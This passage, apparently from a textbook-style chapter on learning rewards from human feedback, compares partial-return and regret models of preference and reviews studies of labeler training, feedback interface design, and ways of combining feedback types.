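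$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here V\* is the highest expected total reward from situation s_t onward, and Q\* is the highest after taking action a_t there.

Their example is a game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the game. Say the goal is five moves to the right, and the two squares to the left each hold a coin. One clip shows two moves toward the coins, and the other shows two moves toward the goal.

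| | Toward the coins | Toward the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | −2 + 2 = 0 | −2 |
| Most reward still available afterwards | 50 − 7 = 43 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Best possible total from the start | 45 | 45 |
| Regret | 45 − (0 + 43) = 2 | 45 − (−2 + 47) = 0 |

With β at 1, the partial return model predicts that 88% of people will choose the coins, and the regret model predicts 12%. If people judge by regret but the learner assumes partial return, it can fit their preference for the second clip only by inferring that they dislike coins, because both clips contain two moves.

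Most training methods assume partial return, although earlier research found that regret described people's choices better. The difference matters less for chat models trained on single answers, because there are no later moves to consider.

### Changing how people answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the model the algorithm assumed. All participants first learned the rules of a delivery game and how many points everything in it was worth. Some then saw each clip's partial return or regret beside it, with no instruction to use the number. Others learned to calculate one of these quantities and practiced with feedback. A third group saw only a reworded question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

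| Change | People per group | Answers fit partial return better | Answers fit regret better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it in one game, test it in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

Showing the quantity is only a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the reward function that the feedback is supposed to reveal. Training and rewording are practical, but the trained groups also saw a different question, so training may not explain the whole shift.

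A better fit did not always lead to a better learned reward. After training in partial return, people's answers fit that model much more closely, yet the rewards learned from them produced good behavior less often than rewards learned from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame limits on what partial return can identify. In the vehicle game, for example, adding 2 points to every move doesn't change the difference between two clips of equal length, so the answers can't rule out a reward with those extra points. Under that reward, a vehicle gains 1 point per move instead of losing 1, so it does best by driving around forever.

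Regret training failed to carry over to a second game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and participants also had to learn a new game. People trained in regret reported more trouble focusing and following the method than those trained in partial return. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's answers already fit regret better than the partial-return group's answers fit partial return. Still, the regret-trained group's answers produced better learned rewards than the untrained group's, which is hard to explain if the training had no effect on the answers.

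Rewording a question can also have the wrong effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider the expected result, including any luck. Instead, it significantly shifted their answers toward regret, which ignores luck.

### Whether the wish stays the same

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they leave the person's reward function alone and change only how the person uses it to answer. They concluded from their data that the interventions had not simply taught people more about the game's rewards. The approach may seem backwards, since an algorithm ought to adapt to people, but they think some mismatch would remain even with a better model of natural choices, and that the most accurate model might be a poor one to learn from.

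The design of the experiments almost guaranteed that the reward function would stay fixed, because players had learned that a coin was worth 1 point and no question about paths would change that. Outside a game, people aren't given point values.

A labeler might compare two long tutoring conversations, one in which the chatbot gives a student the answer at once and another in which it makes the student work it out. The labeler may never have decided how much speed matters compared with learning. Asking about immediate outcomes draws attention to speed, while asking about good decisions draws attention to learning. If the labeler forms a view while answering, the wording influences the view itself. Ghafouri and colleagues would call this a constructed preference.

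Training labelers also makes it harder to notice that a model is wrong. If untrained labelers' answers fit the model badly, the developer has a reason to doubt it, but a good fit after training may show only that the training worked. A better test would be to train one system on the answers to each version of the question, then let people who have seen neither version use both systems.

The case for rewording a question is stronger when the original was vague. When asked "Which do you prefer?", some labelers may judge luck and others skill. Telling them which one the developer means removes an ambiguity in the question, though it doesn't guarantee that their values stay the same.

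### Helping chat users explain what is wrong

Sharma and colleagues, in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people to find out why users of chat assistants give so little useful feedback. They describe four barriers:

- **Common ground:** the assistant loses track of the goal, and the user gives up or starts a new chat.
- **Verifiability:** checking the answer takes so much work that the user skips it.
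- **Communication:** the user can't put the problem into words, and the assistant doesn't ask.
- **Informativeness:** the user writes something like "try again", which doesn't explain what to change.

Some of the less experienced users did not know they could give feedback. A learner that treats their silence as satisfaction wrongly assumes they knew they had that option, just as the robot assumed the peanut shopper had seen both packs.

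The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, which adds tools to an ordinary chat window. Users can highlight a passage in green or red and comment on it, compare two versions side by side, or go back to an earlier point in the conversation. A separate panel shows questions that help them turn a vague complaint into an instruction. Green highlights give a clear sign of approval, which edit logs lack.

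Twenty people completed one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT, in random order.

| Feedback messages | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Said what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Had clear wording | 78% | 85% (not a significant difference) |
| Average length | 242 characters | 585 characters |

The assistants made similar mistakes in both conditions, so the difference probably came from the tools. Some of the extra length may come from highlighted text, which FeedbackGPT adds to the user's message along with the comment. People still wrote vague requests such as "Need one more version", although they felt they were expressing themselves better.

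The 20 participants rated the finished texts and their own productivity about the same with both systems. Nine felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them. Sharma and colleagues propose using highlights and comments as training data, but they did not train a model on them, so the study shows only that people gave more detailed feedback.

### What designers say with a pencil

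Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) took this further step in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*. They asked 21 professional designers at Apple to judge app and web screens written by a language model. Each designer spent 10.5 minutes on each of four feedback formats: choosing the better of two screens, writing comments, marking boxes or points on a screen and attaching notes, and editing the screen in design software.

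To turn the feedback into comparisons, the researchers had a language model rewrite each screen according to the comments or sketches, and recorded the new version as preferred. For edits, they recorded the designer's version as preferred. Six members of the research team then chose the better screen in a sample of the pairs, without knowing which one had been recorded as preferred.

| Format | Screens or pairs collected | Agreement between researchers and the data |
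|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% |
| Sketches with notes | 181 | 63.6% |
| Edits | 64 | 76.1% |

Agreement on the choices was no better than chance. If these agreement rates held for all the data, agreements would outnumber disagreements by about 49 among the sketches, 33 among the edits and 22 among the comments. The choices, though far more numerous, would have slightly more disagreements than agreements.

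Wu and colleagues attribute the low agreement to noise in the labels, but the formats also produced different kinds of pairs. Designers chose between two screens that an automatic score had ranked in the top quarter of those generated for a description. Those screens may often have been about equally good, whereas an edited screen has an obvious advantage over its original. Part of the gap therefore reflects a difference in how hard the comparisons were.

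The trained models provide a more direct comparison. Judges preferred the model trained on sketches overall, and both sketches and edits led to better models than the designers' choices did. The judges, again six members of the research team, did not know which model had made which screen. There were only about 27 comparisons for each pair of models, so small differences between them could be due to chance.

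The format also influenced what designers commented on. They used sketches for small, local remarks, such as a request for larger text, while their written comments more often concerned the whole screen, such as how it organized information. The same designers used every format, in random order, so this difference came from the interface. A developer who collected only sketches might wrongly conclude that designers care mainly about details.

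### What a second channel rules out

Two feedback channels are more informative than one when an interface artifact affects only one of them. The user described earlier liked long and short drafts equally but made more cuts than additions because cutting was easier. We could not tell from the edit log whether this user preferred short drafts. Asking the user to choose between a long draft and a short one could show this because either choice takes one click, although side-by-side choices have their own weaknesses.

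| Explanation | Edits | Side-by-side choices |
|---|---|---|
| The user likes short drafts | Mostly cuts | Mostly short |
| Cutting is easier than adding | Mostly cuts | Evenly split |
| The short draft always appears first, where people click more | As many additions as cuts | Mostly short |
| The user wants detail but finds long text tiring on a phone | Mostly cuts | Mostly short |

If a user mostly cuts text when editing and mostly chooses the shorter draft, neither the effort of adding text nor the position of the short draft can explain both patterns alone. The two together still could, so the developer should also swap the drafts' positions. Swapping them won't remove the effect of using a phone, which pushes both edits and choices toward shorter text, but asking the same user for feedback at a desk could reveal that effect.

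Two questions on one screen can also complement each other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate judgments of outcomes and decisions, and give the example of a lottery. Suppose a ticket costs $2 and wins one time in 1,000. If someone says that winning is better than losing, the prize must be worth more than nothing to them. If they also say that buying the ticket was a bad decision, and they weigh prizes by their odds, the prize must be worth less than $2,000 to them. Each answer gives only one bound, but together they place the prize's value between $0 and $2,000.

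Larian and colleagues work with the same idea in a more general form. They describe a reward function by a list of weights w, one for each feature of behavior, and let Φ be the total amount of each feature in a trajectory. A fully reliable choice then implies

$$w \cdot (\Phi_{\text{chosen}} - \Phi_{\text{rejected}}) \geq 0$$

Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops all yield inequalities of this form. Combining them means keeping only the weights that satisfy every inequality.

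This also shows when combining types of feedback fails. In a building where every wet patch of floor is tiled and every tile is wet, any two paths differ by the same amount in wet floor as in tiles, so all four types of feedback reveal only the sum of the two weights. A robot might learn to avoid tiles when people wanted it to avoid water, and then drive across a wet carpet in the next building. Larian and colleagues proved that some ambiguity of this kind always remains if paths in another environment can differ in a way that paths in the first cannot.

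They address this by choosing the environments before choosing the feedback. At each step, the method adds the environment that contributes the most new inequalities, and then selects the most useful feedback within the chosen environments. They tested it with 50 versions of each of two simulated worlds, ten of which they held back. In the held-back versions, the learned rewards caused no loss in one world and almost none in the other. Feedback drawn at random from the same environments, with the same budget, did worse.

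These results are better evidence for varied environments than for varied feedback, because the method reached zero or nearly zero loss even with a single type of feedback. With unlimited comparisons and no errors, the other three types would add nothing, since every inequality they provide could also come from comparing two trajectories. The case for combining them depends on limited data and on people making different mistakes through different channels, but Larian and colleagues' simulated teacher knew the true reward and never made mistakes.

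Even a weak type of feedback can be useful on a limited budget if it concentrates on what matters. In the second world, which contained lava, randomly chosen emergency stops were more informative than randomly chosen comparisons. The stops came just before the agent entered the lava, while most random pairs of paths hardly differed in how much lava they crossed.

### When averaging is not enough

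Metz and colleagues, in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested combining feedback types in ten simulated environments. They generated six types: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (each a score for a group of similar situations and actions), and comparisons between descriptions. They trained a separate reward model on each type, then averaged the six models' predictions.

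No type of feedback was best for every task. The two types based on descriptions generally did well, but demonstrations were best for a simulated swimmer. Noise reduced accuracy more for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions. For a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah, the average of all six models matched the best single type. For a walking robot, the average did no better than a typical single type, and sometimes did worse.

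Averaging reward signals, unlike ruling out explanations, can let a signal distorted by an artifact outweigh another, as in the earlier example of the frank and flattering answers. A learner can discount the distorted signal only if something indicates that it is wrong, such as a record of how the artifact arises or a separate β for each type of feedback.

Metz and colleagues also tried giving less weight to uncertain predictions. They measured uncertainty by how much predictions differed among several models trained on the same type of feedback. This can detect a lack of data, but it can miss distorted feedback, because models trained on the same distortion may well make similar predictions. In preliminary tests, selected combinations worked better than all six types together, so adding a type of feedback can make results worse.

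The feedback in these tests was simulated, and its errors had no consistent direction. Interface artifacts usually have a consistent direction, so the tests don't show how well combinations handle them.

### The price of a wider channel

Designers in Wu and colleagues' study took about 12 seconds to make a choice and nearly three and a half minutes to make an edit. A form that asks for more detail also tires people, as the regret training probably did.

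Some redesigns reduce the effort instead. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let people sort clips of a robot into two groups and say which group is better. In an evaluation with experts, this produced 86.7% more preferences than showing one pair at a time. In simulations of six robot tasks, the final reward was 69% higher. With five clips in each group, one answer implies up to 25 preferences between pairs, but one clip in the wrong group makes up to five of them wrong.

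Other redesigns make judging easier without letting people say more. Shi describes DxHF, which splits two chatbot answers into separate claims and links the similar ones. This makes it easier to see where the answers differ, but people still enter a single choice.

A longer form can also change who responds. Suppose 600 users find an answer too long and 400 find an error in it. With a thumbs-down button, one in ten of each group presses it, so the developer gets 100 presses and no reasons. The developer replaces the button with a form. One in ten of the users who found an error still responds, but only one in 50 of those who found the answer too long does. The developer gets 40 complaints about errors and 12 about length. Each complaint is clearer than a thumbs-down, but errors now look more than three times as common as excessive length, even though fewer users found one.

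The developer could keep the button and ask a random sample of the people who press it why they did, with enough payment or follow-up that nearly all of them answer. In this example, about 60% would mention length. The sample would exclude users who never press the button, so the developer would also have to ask some of them.
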